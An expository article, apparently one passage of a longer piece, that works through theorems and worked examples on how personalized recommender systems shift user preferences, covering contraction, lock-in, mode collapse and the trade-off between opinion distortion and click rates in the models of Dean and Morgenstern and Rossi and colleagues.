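# Fixed Points and Stability of User Preferences Under Personalized Recommendation: What the Theorems Show

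## What does it mean for preferences to be stable?

A recommender system is software that uses a person's clicks, ratings and viewing time to choose the few videos, news articles, songs or products they will see next from a catalogue too large to browse. For most of the field's history, engineers treated a person's taste as a fixed quantity that the software had to estimate. Since the late 2010s, a smaller group of researchers, several of them control theorists, has studied what happens when taste changes in response to what the software shows. They model the person and the software as a pair of coupled equations and ask where the person's preferences end up. Their results are theorems about those equations, and each depends on an assumption about how people change.

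### The loop

A user's preference state is the number, or list of numbers, that describes what they like at a given time. In each round, the recommender shows an item and the user responds with a click, a rating or nothing. The recommender's model of the user then changes, and so does the user's preference state. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) point out that the traditional literature tracks only the change in the model. Their diagram adds an arrow from the item and the response to the user's next state, which closes the feedback loop.

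Whether the user responds well to an item depends on affinity, the match between the two. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) adopts the usual model, in which the user and the item are both vectors whose coordinates stand for attributes such as genre or theme. Affinity is the inner product of these vectors, so a user at (0.6, 0.8) has an affinity of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 for an item at (1, 0).

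Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a case simple enough to work through by hand. One user holds an opinion between −1 and 1 on a single issue, and every article is either for (+1) or against (−1). The chance of a click is ½ + ½ × opinion × position. If the user starts at 0.30, a favourable article has a 65% chance of a click and an unfavourable one 35%. With the parameters of the paper's first simulation, one favourable article moves the opinion to 0.405 even if the user doesn't click, because seeing the headline is enough. The next favourable article then has about a 70% chance of a click. The recommender never observes the opinion. It records only how often it has shown each kind of article and how many clicks each kind has received.

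A greedy recommender shows the item with the highest expected click or rating now and ignores how that item will affect later tastes. A far-sighted recommender maximises the sum of clicks or ratings over many rounds, so it takes that effect into account. If one kind of item does well early, a greedy recommender stops gathering evidence about the rest. Designers therefore add exploration, which means deliberately showing items that do not currently look best. In most of their simulations, Rossi and colleagues have the recommender show the position with the better click ratio 95% of the time and the other position 5% of the time. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) instead have the recommender draw an item at random at fixed intervals and keep it only if the response beats the best so far. In both models an exploratory item affects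 the user's tastes exactly as any other item would, so measuring a taste also changes it.

### A user in one line

Strip the user down to a single equation:

x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) + 0.3 r

Here x(t) is the user's opinion in round t and r is the position of the item shown. Each round, the new opinion is 70% of the old opinion plus 30% of the item's position. This is the user model of Lanzetti and colleagues with a memory weight of 0.7 and no pull back towards the initial opinion. If the user starts at 0 and sees an item at 1 every round, the opinion moves to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 over the first four rounds and reaches 0.97 after ten.

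A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Setting x = 0.7x + 0.3r gives x = r, so the only fixed point is at the item itself. It is stable, meaning that the state returns to it after a small disturbance. If a user has settled at r = 1 and something knocks their opinion down to 0.6, the next values are 0.72 and 0.80, and the gap keeps shrinking by 30% each round. A fixed point can also be unstable. Under the rule x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t), zero is a fixed point, but if a user starts at 0.01, their distance from zero grows by 10% each round.

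The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states that lead to it. If the recommender always shows the same item, the basin is the whole line. If it instead has two items, at −1 and +1, and greedily shows whichever is nearer to the user, there are two stable fixed points, one at each item, and zero divides their basins. A user who starts at 0.1 moves to 0.37, then 0.56, and on towards 1. A user who starts at −0.1 moves to −0.37, then −0.56, and on towards −1. The two users approach opposite items even though they started close together and their preferences change by the same rule.

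In the one-item case a control engineer would call the system stable without hesitation, and yet the user has moved all the way to the item. The word can stand for any of three claims:

- preferences converge, which means that they settle down somewhere;
- preferences return after a disturbance;
- preferences stay where they began, or close to it.

If the recommender always shows the same item, preferences converge and recover from disturbances, but they change along the way unless the user starts at r. The opposite happens if the recommender instead shows an item exactly at the user's current opinion every round, so that r = x(t). The equation becomes x(t+1) = x(t), so every opinion is a fixed point and an undisturbed user never drifts. But if something moves the opinion from 0 to 0.4, it stays at 0.4, because the recommender then shows items at 0.4.

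From here on, "stationary preferences" means the last claim on the list, and "drift" means the distance between present and initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern make the same distinction by scoring a recommender on both the user's affinity for the item being shown and the match between the user's present and initial preferences. Showing a single liked item forever scores very well on affinity, because in their model the user's preferences come to match the item. But the second score falls by the distance between that item and the user's initial preferences.

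### The contraction theorem

Stefan Banach's theorem of 1922 explains why the one-line user has to converge. Write F for the update rule, so that x(t+1) = F(x(t)). The condition is

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ ρ |x − y| for all states x and y, with a single constant ρ < 1.

Suppose one round multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor ρ < 1. Then the rule has exactly one fixed point, and every starting state approaches it, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least that factor each round. The state has to settle because its successive steps shrink geometrically, so their total length is finite. There cannot be two fixed points, because the rule would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. For the one-line user with a fixed item, ρ is 0.7.

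Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, list among the advantages of contracting systems that "initial conditions are forgotten exponentially quickly". This is useful when designing a controller. Here, however, the initial condition is what the user liked before the recommender arrived, so a theorem that proves convergence by contraction also proves that those original preferences eventually stop affecting the user's later ones.

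The theorem does bound drift, but only weakly. The distance from the start to the fixed point is at most the length of the first step divided by 1 − ρ. In the example, the first step and 1 − ρ are both 0.3, so the bound is 1, which is exactly how far the user moves. A more stubborn user, who keeps 99% of the old opinion each round, takes a first step of only 0.01. But 1 − ρ is now also 0.01, so the bound is still 1, and the user drifts just as far, only more slowly.

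The contraction condition needs a single constant ρ. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues state the condition as a ratio below 1 at every step, and they conclude that a user who meets it will not degenerate (their term for interest that moves arbitrarily far from its initial value). As printed, the condition is too weak. For example, the rule F(x) = √(x² + 1) brings any two states closer together, so the ratio is always below 1, but it approaches 1 as x grows, so no constant below 1 works for all pairs. A user who starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.41, 1.73, and reaches 10 after a hundred rounds. The steps keep shrinking, but the interest grows without limit. Requiring one bound below 1 for all pairs, as Banach did, fixes the condition.

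A recommender can also destroy contraction in a user who would otherwise have it. The one-line user contracts with ρ = 0.7 when shown only one of the two items in the catalogue, whichever it is. When the greedy recommender chooses between the items, opinions of 0.1 and −0.1 move to 0.37 and −0.37, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.74. Knowing how people respond to a given item is therefore not enough to determine how they behave inside the loop, and one has to analyse the rule for choosing items together with the rule for changing tastes.

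### When chance enters

Exploration makes the sequence of items random, and theorems about random sequences usually hold "almost surely", which means with probability 1. Suppose the recommender tosses a fair coin each round to choose between the items at −1 and +1. It could choose +1 forever, but the probability of that is zero (twenty in a row is already rarer than one in a million). A result that holds almost surely can fail only on a set of sequences with total probability zero. However, an event that almost surely happens may still take longer to occur than anyone will ever use the platform.

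Under the coin toss, the one-line user's opinion never settles. A user at 0.9 who sees the item at −1, for example, drops to 0.33 in a single round. But the probability distribution of the opinion, or how likely each range of values is, does settle. By the variance formula of Lanzetti and colleagues, it ends up with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.42, wherever the user started. The probability that the opinion is above 0.5 is practically the same in round 1,000 and round 1,001, although the opinion itself has changed in between. The effect of a disturbance can also fade without preferences ever converging to a point. If two copies of the user see the same random items, the gap between their opinions shrinks by 30% each round.

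The difference matters for measurement because surveys measure distributions. Lanzetti and colleagues give an example in which a population's opinions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The recommender draws one item for each user at random from the same bell curve and shows that user the same item forever. If users feel no pull from their initial opinions, each converges to their own item. The final distribution of opinions is then the same as the first, and a poll would show no change. Yet the average squared shift per person is 2σ², so a typical person moves about 1.4σ, which is also the typical distance between two people drawn at random from the population. The same pattern appeared in their simulations with a different starting distribution and regular exploration. When attachment to initial opinions was weak, individuals moved most under the settings where the population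 as a whole moved least. The pattern faded as attachment grew.

### Where the user models come from

The equations for the user come from opinion dynamics, a field older than recommender systems. In the French–DeGroot model, which grew out of work by John French in 1956, each person in a network repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. If the network is reasonably well connected, everyone eventually agrees. The one-line user above is such a person with a single neighbour, the item, which stays fixed. The Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990 adds a permanent pull towards each person's initial opinion, so disagreement can persist however long the averaging continues. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) cover both in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, among four models from the 1950s to the 1990s, and note that these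 models have been studied rigorously only recently.

Research on recommender systems developed separately from research on opinion dynamics. Davidson and Ye (2025) write in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* that recommender researchers worked on better filtering algorithms and paid little attention to how content changes opinions over time, while opinion dynamics researchers concentrated on influence between peers and overlooked the recommender. They count the model of Rossi and colleagues among the first to combine the two.

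Later theorems use three families of user model. In the reinforcing family, users show biased assimilation, meaning that they move towards content they already agree with and away from content they disagree with. Dean and Morgenstern's version keeps every preference vector at length 1, so it lies on a sphere. In the anchored family, which includes the models of Rossi and of Lanzetti, users follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with the recommended item in place of the neighbours. In the unbounded family of Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest in an item is a number with no upper or lower limit, and the user's response each time the item is shown can raise or lower it further.

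Even if a user is shown the same item forever, the long-run result depends heavily on the choice of model family. A reinforcing user ends at the item or at its exact opposite, depending only on whether the initial affinity was positive or negative. An anchored user stops somewhere between the initial opinion and the item. An unbounded user can keep liking or disliking the item more and more. In Jiang and colleagues' simplest equation, next round's interest is (1 + k) times the present interest plus a constant b, and a small change in k can determine whether interest settles. If 1 + k lies strictly between −1 and 1, interest settles at −b/k, and setting k = −0.3 and b = 0.3r reproduces the one-line user. If k is even slightly positive, interest diverges unless it starts exactly at the fixed point.

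None of this shows which family describes real people. Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that users tire quickly of very similar content, which works against reinforcement, but their model leaves this effect out. Davidson and Ye cite extensive data supporting the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but that model describes how people influence one another, so the data are only indirect evidence about how someone responds to a feed.

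## Where do tastes end up when people move towards what they like?

Dean and Morgenstern's version of the reinforcing user is simple enough to solve exactly. The user's tastes p and each item q are vectors of length 1, so their affinity p·q is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if the user's tastes point straight at the item, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. When the user sees q, their tastes change to

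p̃ = p + η (p·q) q

and then shrink back to length 1. A user who likes the item (p·q > 0) moves towards it, and a user who dislikes it moves away. The step size η sets how far, and it is the same for every item.

Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019) first devised the rule in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* to describe advertising campaigns that reach a whole population at once. They defend the fixed length as a "budget of importance", meaning that someone who comes to care more about one topic has to care less about the others.

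Commercial systems already score items in much the same way. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes today's standard design as two neural networks, one turning the user into a vector and the other the item, with the score typically being the inner product of the two vectors.

### One item, many times

Suppose the recommender shows the same item every round, and let θ be the angle between the user and the item. Split p into a part along q, of length cos θ, and a part at right angles to q, of length sin θ. The update multiplies the first part by 1 + η and leaves the second alone. Shrinking the vector back to length 1 scales both parts equally, so their ratio doesn't change. That ratio is tan θ, and therefore

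tan θ(t) = tan θ(0) / (1 + η)^t.

In this example, η = 0.1 and the user starts at 80°, which is an affinity of only 0.17. The last column of the table follows a second user, whose step size shrinks as 1/(t+1), so each item matters less than the one before.

| Rounds | Angle, η = 0.1 | Affinity, η = 0.1 | Angle, fading step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80° | 0.17 | 80° |
| 10 | 65° | 0.42 | 27° |
| 30 | 18° | 0.95 | 10° |
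| 50 | 3° | 0.999 | 6° |

With constant η, the user moves slowly at first, by 1° on the first showing, because people respond weakly to items they barely like. The movement is fastest around 45°, at 2.7° per showing, and slows again near the item, where little distance is left.

Proposition 1 in the paper is the same result written in squared cosines, but the printed formula has (1 + η)^(−t) where it should have (1 + η)^(−2t), as the proof shows. Under the printed formula, this user would be 28° from the item after 50 rounds instead of 3°.

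More surprisingly, the fading user also ends up at the item, even though their steps shrink towards zero. Each round divides tan θ by 1 plus that round's step size, and for steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... these factors multiply to t + 1, which grows without limit. If the steps shrank as 1, 1/4, 1/9, ..., the factors would multiply to only about 3.7, and the user would stop 57° away from the item. So whether people end up at the item depends on how fast they become set in their ways, and the paper's proof covers only step sizes that are constant or fade like 1/t.

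It is also unclear how long 50 rounds would take a real person, since η would have to be estimated from data. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) find that the literature on such models focuses on anticipating and controlling effects on society, and much less on monitoring actual interactions. They mention one test, by Leqi and colleagues (2023), that rejected the assumption that an item's appeal stays fixed as people consume it. That is evidence for some kind of change, but not for this rule in particular. In other models from the same survey, tastes move away from what the recommender shows.

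### Which resting points are stable?

If the recommender only shows q, the fixed points are q, its opposite −q, and every direction at right angles to q. On a globe with q at the north pole, users who start in the northern hemisphere end at the north pole, and those who start in the southern hemisphere end at the south pole. Users exactly on the equator have zero affinity for the item and don't move.

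The poles are stable. Near either of them, each round multiplies a small disturbance by 1/(1 + η). The equator is unstable because a user slightly north of it moves further away, with the gap growing by about 10% per round when η = 0.1. A disturbance along the equator neither grows nor fades. Because the rule has more than one fixed point, it cannot be a contraction, so Banach's theorem doesn't apply. Even two users in the same hemisphere can separate for a while. If they start at 80° and 85° from the item, in the same direction, the gap between them widens from 5° to 12° after ten rounds and 15° after thirty, then falls to 3° after fifty. Their tastes therefore differ more at round thirty than at the start, even though both users are moving towards the same pole.

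A user picked at random has probability zero of being exactly on the equator, but users are often close to it when vectors have many coordinates. De Pasquale and colleagues report that matrix-factorization models usually have between 20 and 100. In 100 dimensions, a random user and a random item typically have an affinity of about 0.1, positive or negative, so a user with a positive affinity starts about 84° from the item. Starting that far away delays the user, but not by much. With η = 0.1, they need 24 rounds to get within 45° of the item.

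The poles are symmetric because an item and its exact opposite have identical effects on the user. If you replace q by −q in the update, the two minus signs cancel. Hązła and colleagues admit that this might look cynical. In its defence they cite an experiment in which social media users who followed accounts from the other side tended to keep their views, often in a more extreme form. They also concede that other research finds that exposure to conflicting views reduces polarization in certain settings. Taken literally, the rule implies that a user who sees only content at 170° from their tastes, which they detest, ends up at the opposite of that content, only 10° from where they started.

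It also makes direct persuasion impossible. A user at 100° from an item only moves further away, however often they see it. But if the user is first shown an item halfway between them and the original one until they have nearly reached it, the original is then only about 50° away, close enough for them to like it. Hązła and colleagues think that much real persuasion works like this, by arguing that something is good because it resembles something the listener already approves of.

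Much of this holds without the exact formula. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, replace the inner product in the update with any function that has the same sign and, unless affinity is exactly zero, stays above some minimum size. The exact tangent formula no longer holds, but tan θ still shrinks by at least a fixed factor every round if the user likes the item. The key assumption is that liking an item always pulls the user towards it and disliking it always pushes them away, with a strength that never fades towards zero.

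### Lock-in

So far the recommender has had no choice of item. If it instead chooses greedily from a catalogue, with p known exactly, could it start with one item and later switch to another, moving the user across the sphere in stages?

It could not, provided that the user likes at least one item. Let q be the best item at present, with affinity a = p·q > 0, and let r be any other item. After the user sees q, and before the vector shrinks back to length 1, the two affinities are

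p̃·q = a + ηa and p̃·r = p·r + ηa (q·r).

Comparing p̃·r with p̃·q term by term, we have p·r ≤ a because q was the best item, and q·r < 1 because two different vectors of length 1 always have an inner product below 1. So p̃·r is strictly smaller than p̃·q. Shrinking the vector divides both by the same length, so their order stays the same. Item q is therefore still the best, the recommender shows it again, and the same argument applies at every later step. If q and r were tied at the start, showing q once breaks the tie. The proof also covers the more general users in Lin and colleagues' model, because it only assumes a push towards q of some positive size.

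The one-item result then applies. The user's tastes move along the shortest arc to the item that was nearest at the start, and stop there. The final drift equals the initial angle to that item, and drift never exceeds that angle along the way. Recommending any other liked item forever would move the user's tastes further.

Lock-in also occurs when tastes aren't modelled as points on a sphere. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) contains a similar lemma for users who move in a straight line towards the creator they watch. If the creators don't move, a greedy recommender keeps showing each user the same creator, and the user moves closer to that creator.

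### What the nearest-item bound depends on

A bound equal to the distance to the nearest item is small only if the catalogue has an item close to the user. If tastes have two coordinates, six evenly spaced items are enough to keep everyone's drift to 30° or less. In 20 dimensions, the directions within 30° of one item make up about one five-millionth of all possible directions, so a catalogue would need more than five million items to give every possible user the same guarantee. Real users' tastes presumably aren't spread evenly over all directions, and a platform only needs items near the users it has. But someone with unusual tastes may have no item nearby, and then the bound allows a large drift.

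The same goes for the one-line user when the only items are at the two extremes. In a version by De Pasquale and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 1, users who start between 0.3 and 0.7 end at 0 or 1. This is largely due to the catalogue. If it had five evenly spaced items and the recommender showed each user the nearest one, nobody in this example would move by more than 0.125.

The outcome also depends on how accurately the recommender estimates the user's tastes. Suppose one item is 30° to the user's left and another is 40° to their right, and the recommender shows the right-hand item because its estimate is wrong. With η = 0.1, two showings move the user just over 5° to the right, which makes the right-hand item the nearest. If the recommender corrected its estimate at this point, it would still lock in on the item at 40°, and the later ratings would not reveal the original error.

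Dean and Morgenstern also give every item the same η. Lock-in doesn't require this if the recommender ranks items by affinity before viewing, because the proof uses only the displayed item's η. But if people rate an item after it has already changed them, a distant item with a larger η can get the highest rating and be selected.

Another condition is that the user likes at least one item. Suppose the catalogue holds only two items, 100° away on either side of the user, who mildly dislikes both. The recommender shows the less disliked one, which pushes the user towards the other until that one becomes the less disliked. With η = 0.1, the user stays within about 1° of where they began and gives poor ratings forever, so there is no lock-in and hardly any drift. If the catalogue held only one of these items, the same user would move 80°, to the point opposite it.

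Finally, clicks may not indicate liking. De Pasquale and colleagues caution that people sometimes engage with content that offends or enrages them. If users clicked as readily on what they hate as on what they love, a greedy recommender would show the item with the strongest affinity, whether positive or negative. The lock-in argument still holds, and the user ends at the item they love or at the opposite of the item they hate. Their drift is no larger than before. I don't find this very reassuring, because it depends entirely on the assumption that an item and its opposite have the same effect.

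### High ratings come cheaply

Dean and Morgenstern measure a recommender's performance by its regret, the total shortfall from a perfect rating of 1 in every round. If tastes were fixed, an item at 80° would earn 0.17 each time, and regret would grow by 0.83 every round without end. When tastes move, the shortfall dies away. For an item that the user likes, 1 − cos θ is never more than tan² θ, and tan² θ shrinks by a factor of (1 + η)² per round. Adding up the geometric series gives

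total regret ≤ tan² θ(0) × (1 + η)² / (η² + 2η),

however many rounds there are. This is Proposition 3. The printed version has η² + 1 in place of (1 + η)², which is not what the proof yields. (It happens to be true anyway, because 1 − cos θ is in fact at most half of tan² θ.)

For the user who starts 80° from the item, with η = 0.1, the total shortfall from perfect ratings is about 13, while the bound is 185. For an item 20° away, the shortfall would be about 0.4. Over a thousand rounds, the average rating is 0.987 for the distant item and 0.9996 for the near one. A platform that looked only at those averages would judge both recommenders excellent, although one moved the user by 80° and the other by 20°.

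The recommender doesn't need to know much about the user to achieve this. In Proposition 4's explore-then-commit method, it starts with two items that point in clearly different directions. The user likes only one of them, and the recommender doesn't know which. It picks one at random, shows it for a fixed number of rounds and adds up the noisy ratings. If the total is zero or more, it permanently keeps that item; otherwise, it permanently switches to the other.

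The number of exploratory rounds is σ² log T / a², where T is the total number of rounds, σ measures the noise in the ratings, and a is the smallest absolute value among three affinities: the user's with each of the two items, and the items' with each other. Expected regret is then at most 2 + C/a⁴ + σ² log T / a², where C is the constant from Proposition 3. The method works because repetition strengthens the user's existing reaction. Ratings of a liked item rise and those of a disliked item fall, so the sign of the reaction becomes easier to distinguish from the noise. Showing a disliked item never turns the user against the other, because the two items point in broadly opposite directions.

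In one example, the two items are exact opposites, the user starts 60° from the one they like, σ = 1 and T = 1,000. Exploration takes 28 rounds. Opposite items have the same effect on tastes, so the user moves towards the liked item in every round, whichever item the recommender shows. With η = 0.1, they are 7° away from it when exploration ends. The recommender has moved them by 53° while learning only which of the two items they like. On their conference poster, Dean and Morgenstern state that with opposites in the catalogue "very little needs to be known about users or items".

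The guarantee is weak when affinities are small. At a = 0.1, the typical size for random vectors in 100 dimensions, C/a⁴ is about 58,000. Regret can't exceed 2 per round, so the bound is trivial for anyone who sees fewer than about 29,000 items. The method may still do well in such cases, but the proposition doesn't prove it.

In this model, ratings rise for any item on the user's side that the recommender repeats for long enough. Rising ratings are therefore not evidence that the recommender has understood the user better, and a high final rating is not evidence that the item suited the user at the start. The early ratings are more informative about that initial fit, at 0.17 for the item at 80° and 0.94 for the one at 20°. Keeping preferences near their initial value is a separate goal, and Dean and Morgenstern use randomized recommendations for it.

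### Mode collapse

For a whole population, lock-in divides the sphere into regions, one around each item. Every user who starts in a region and likes its item ends at that item. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety mode collapse. If two users start at 20° and 80° from the same item, and it is the nearest item for both, each has an affinity above 0.998 for it after 50 rounds with η = 0.1. Ordinary noise in the ratings would hide the remaining difference between them.

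A population polarizes when its tastes end up at two opposite positions. The update produces this outcome if everyone sees the same item q, as in a broadcast, with some users at q and the rest at −q. Personalization can prevent this by moving different people towards different items. Suppose that tastes have two coordinates, users are spread evenly around the circle, and the catalogue has four items at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The population then settles into four equal groups, one at each item, instead of two opposed camps. Nobody moves more than 45°, but all the variety within each quarter of the circle is lost. Personalized recommendation can still polarize people if the catalogue contains only two opposite items.

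Dean and Morgenstern add that if there are fewer items than users, the final preferences will have a lower variance than the initial ones. This is true of a group that collapses onto one item, but not of populations in general. In the four-item example, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is exactly 1 both before and after. If users are instead spread evenly between −40° and +40° and the only two items are at −45° and +45°, the variance rises from 0.15 to 0.5, because people who began with mild differences end up in two tight groups at right angles to each other. A measure of overall diversity would rise, even though everyone on the same side of the middle now has the same tastes.

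## Does attachment to an initial opinion stop the drift?

A reinforcing user who likes an item ends up exactly at it. Users in the anchored family never stop feeling a pull back towards the opinion they started with, which Rossi and colleagues call a prejudice. Their rule for the next opinion is

o(t+1) = α o₀ + β o(t) + γ r(t)

where o₀ is the prejudice, o(t) the present opinion and r(t) the position of the article shown, +1 or −1. The weights α, β and γ are non-negative and add up to 1, so each new opinion is a weighted average of prejudice, memory and news.

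If the user sees the same position r in every round, the opinion settles at (α o₀ + γ r)/(α + γ), which is a fraction γ/(α + γ) of the way from the prejudice o₀ to the article's position r. In the paper's first simulations α = γ = 0.15 and β = 0.7, so the opinion moves half the distance. Someone who starts at 0.3 and sees only favourable articles (r = 1) settles at 0.65. Attachment limits the drift but doesn't prevent it, and the fraction of the distance covered depends only on the ratio of α to γ. Memory affects only the speed, since by the contraction theorem the remaining distance is multiplied by β each round.

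Attachment changes the outcome when every item exactly matches the user's current opinion. Without attachment, any disturbance to that opinion is permanent, but with it the disturbance shrinks by a fraction α each round and the opinion returns to o₀. However, Rossi and colleagues' catalogue contains only the two extremes, so no article matches a user whose opinion is 0.3.

### Early luck

Rossi and colleagues assume that even unclicked articles move the user's opinion, based on research which found that people often change their opinions on very little information. This assumption also isolates the recommender's effect, because the user prefers to click on agreeable articles but is influenced equally by agreeable and disagreeable ones. If the articles were chosen by coin toss, their effects would cancel on average and the mean opinion would settle at α o₀/(α + γ), which is 0.15 for the user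 who starts at 0.3. Any further lean to one side comes from how the recommender selects articles.

The recommender first shows one article from each position, in random order. After that, it shows an article from the position with the higher click ratio with probability 1 − ε, and from the other position with probability ε. It breaks ties with a coin toss.

For the user at 0.3, the favourable position has a 41% chance of being ahead after the first two articles and the unfavourable one a 13% chance; otherwise they are tied. If the unfavourable position is ahead, it stays ahead at least until the user clicks on a favourable article, and with ε = 0.05 the recommender shows one only every twenty rounds on average. Two more unfavourable articles are enough to take the opinion below zero. From then on the user really is more likely to click on unfavourable articles, so the click record supports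 the position that got ahead by chance.

### Two places to end up

Suppose that +1 keeps the better click record. The average position of the next article is then (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. Writing m(t) for the average opinion, we get

m(t+1) = α o₀ + β m(t) + γ(1 − 2ε).

Setting m(t+1) = m(t) gives the limit. If −1 keeps the better record, the last term changes sign, so the two limits are

(α o₀ ± γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ).

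With o₀ = 0.3, α = γ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05, the two limits are 0.6 and −0.3, so a mildly positive user can end on the negative side. The gap between the limits is 2γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ), which is 0.9 here and doesn't depend on the prejudice. Two people with the same starting opinion and the same weights can end up almost half the scale apart because of a few early clicks.

The chance of a click is ½ + ½ × opinion × position, so if +1 leads, the long-run click rate is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε) × 0.6 = 0.77. If −1 leads, it is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε) × 0.3 = 0.635. With random articles, the rate is 0.5.

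So the platform loses clicks when this user ends on the negative side, but its exploration doesn't reveal the loss. A user at −0.3 clicks on 65% of unfavourable articles and 35% of favourable ones. Showing an occasional favourable article measures only the user's current taste. To observe the 77% rate, the recommender would have to keep showing favourable articles until the user's opinion had changed.

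Both limits lie a fraction γ/(α + γ) of the way from the prejudice to an article position of ±(1 − 2ε). With any γ above zero, a user who stays on the side they started on therefore becomes more extreme on average if their prejudice is weaker than 1 − 2ε, which is 0.9 here. Rossi and colleagues report that most of their simulated users did become more extreme. They call this polarization, although it concerns one person's distance from neutrality, not a population splitting into two camps. For a user with a prejudice of 0.3, the drift towards the positive side stays below 0.1 only if α is more than five times γ.

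### Who can end on either side?

A lead for −1 can last only if it produces a user who prefers −1 articles. In the long run, the click ratio for +1 minus the ratio for −1 equals the average opinion, so the lower of the two limits has to be negative. This requires

o₀ < (γ/α)(1 − 2ε).

By symmetry, a lead for +1 can last only if o₀ is above −(γ/α)(1 − 2ε). Users whose prejudice lies between these two values can end on either side, while those with stronger prejudices can end on only one. With α = γ and ε = 0.05, the values are ±0.9, so nearly everyone falls between them. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, they shrink to ±0.45. Rossi and colleagues used this second pair of weights to run 1,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each of a range of prejudices, and the outcomes closely matched the predicted range.

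The threshold does not give the probability that either side wins. In further simulations with a prejudice of 0.33 and many combinations of weights, the positive side won in half to all of the runs, depending on the weights. It won every run when γ was small and α was large, as the threshold predicts.

### What has a proof and what rests on simulation

The two limits are conditional averages over runs in which one position keeps the lead from the end of the opening pair onwards. Rossi and colleagues observed in simulation that runs settle into a lasting majority, but they did not prove it. In one of their plotted runs, −1 dominated the early rounds before +1 took over for good. Their 2022 slides still list justifying the assumptions of the analysis as an open problem.

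Even the conditional calculation skips a step, because the recursion treats two different groups of runs as the same. The average in round t+1 covers only runs in which +1 still leads in round t, a slightly smaller group than the average in round t covers. This affects the early rounds, but not the limit if there is a positive probability that the lead lasts forever. The share of surviving runs that lose the lead in round t must then fall to zero, and so does the difference between the two averages.

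A lead is likely to last. After 1,000 rounds with −1 ahead, the user at −0.3 has seen about 50 favourable articles and clicked on about 17 of them. For +1 to draw level, the user would have needed to click on about 33, roughly four and a half standard deviations above the expected number. The margin grows with time because both ratios become more precise. This suggests that a late change of lead is very unlikely, but it does not prove that every run eventually stops changing.

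Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, use a method that might close this gap for related models. They approximate the random loop by differential equations that describe its average behaviour over long periods. Their recommender treats tastes as fixed, but users' preferences move towards whatever it shows. They find that algorithms that explore less can polarize preferences.

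The opinion itself keeps fluctuating even when its average is stable. With +1 in the lead, the example user's opinion varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It approaches 0.65 during runs of favourable articles, and a single unfavourable article then lowers it to 0.35.

### The price of fewer distortions

Rossi and colleagues define opinion distortion as the difference between the average opinion under the recommender and the average under random articles. Its size is γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ), or 0.45 in the example. Distortion differs from drift because random articles cause no distortion by definition, yet they move the user's opinion from 0.3 to 0.15.

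Raising ε reduces the distortion, and it also reduces clicks. For the same user:

| ε | Average opinion if +1 leads | Click rate | Average opinion if −1 leads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 67.5% | −0.20 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 60% | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 54.5% | lead can't last | – |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |

At ε = 0.35 the average drift is zero and the negative outcome is no longer sustainable. However, the recommender's gain over random articles falls to 4.5 percentage points, from 27 at ε = 0.05. Choosing this value also requires knowing the user's prejudice, because the average drift is zero only when 1 − 2ε equals o₀.

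Write D for the distortion, positive if +1 leads and negative if −1 leads. The gain in click rate over random articles is

½ (α/γ) o₀ D + ½ ((α + γ)/γ) D².

This formula no longer contains the exploration rate ε, so for a given user, changing ε moves the recommender along a fixed curve of gain against distortion. No value of ε gives more clicks for the same distortion. For a neutral user (o₀ = 0), the gain is proportional to the square of the distortion, so halving the distortion reduces the gain by three quarters.

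Across users with different weights, the click rate also rises with the gap between the two limits. The average of the two click rates is ½ + ¼(1 − 2ε) × the gap. Rossi and colleagues simulated 116 combinations of weights with ε = 0.05, and the neutral users fell on this line. Users with a prejudice of 0.33 fell above it, but their click rate also rose with the gap.

Much of this link comes directly from the click rule. A neutral user clicks on half of all articles whatever the recommender does, so the recommender can get a click rate above 50% only from a user who leans to one side. Changing opinions accounts for only part of the gain. If the user at 0.3 could not be influenced at all, a recommender that had correctly identified their side would still get a click rate of 63.5% with ε = 0.05. In the 77% case, half of the gain over random articles therefore comes from matching the user's existing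 taste and half from strengthening it.

### What if only clicked articles count?

Rossi and colleagues assume that every article influences the user's opinion, whether or not the user reads it. They call this assumption conservative, arguing that the bias could only be stronger if only the articles a user reads had any influence. Whether they are right depends on what happens to the opinion in a round without a click. If it stays exactly where it was, the limits move outwards, from 0.60 and −0.30 to about 0.64 and −0.32.

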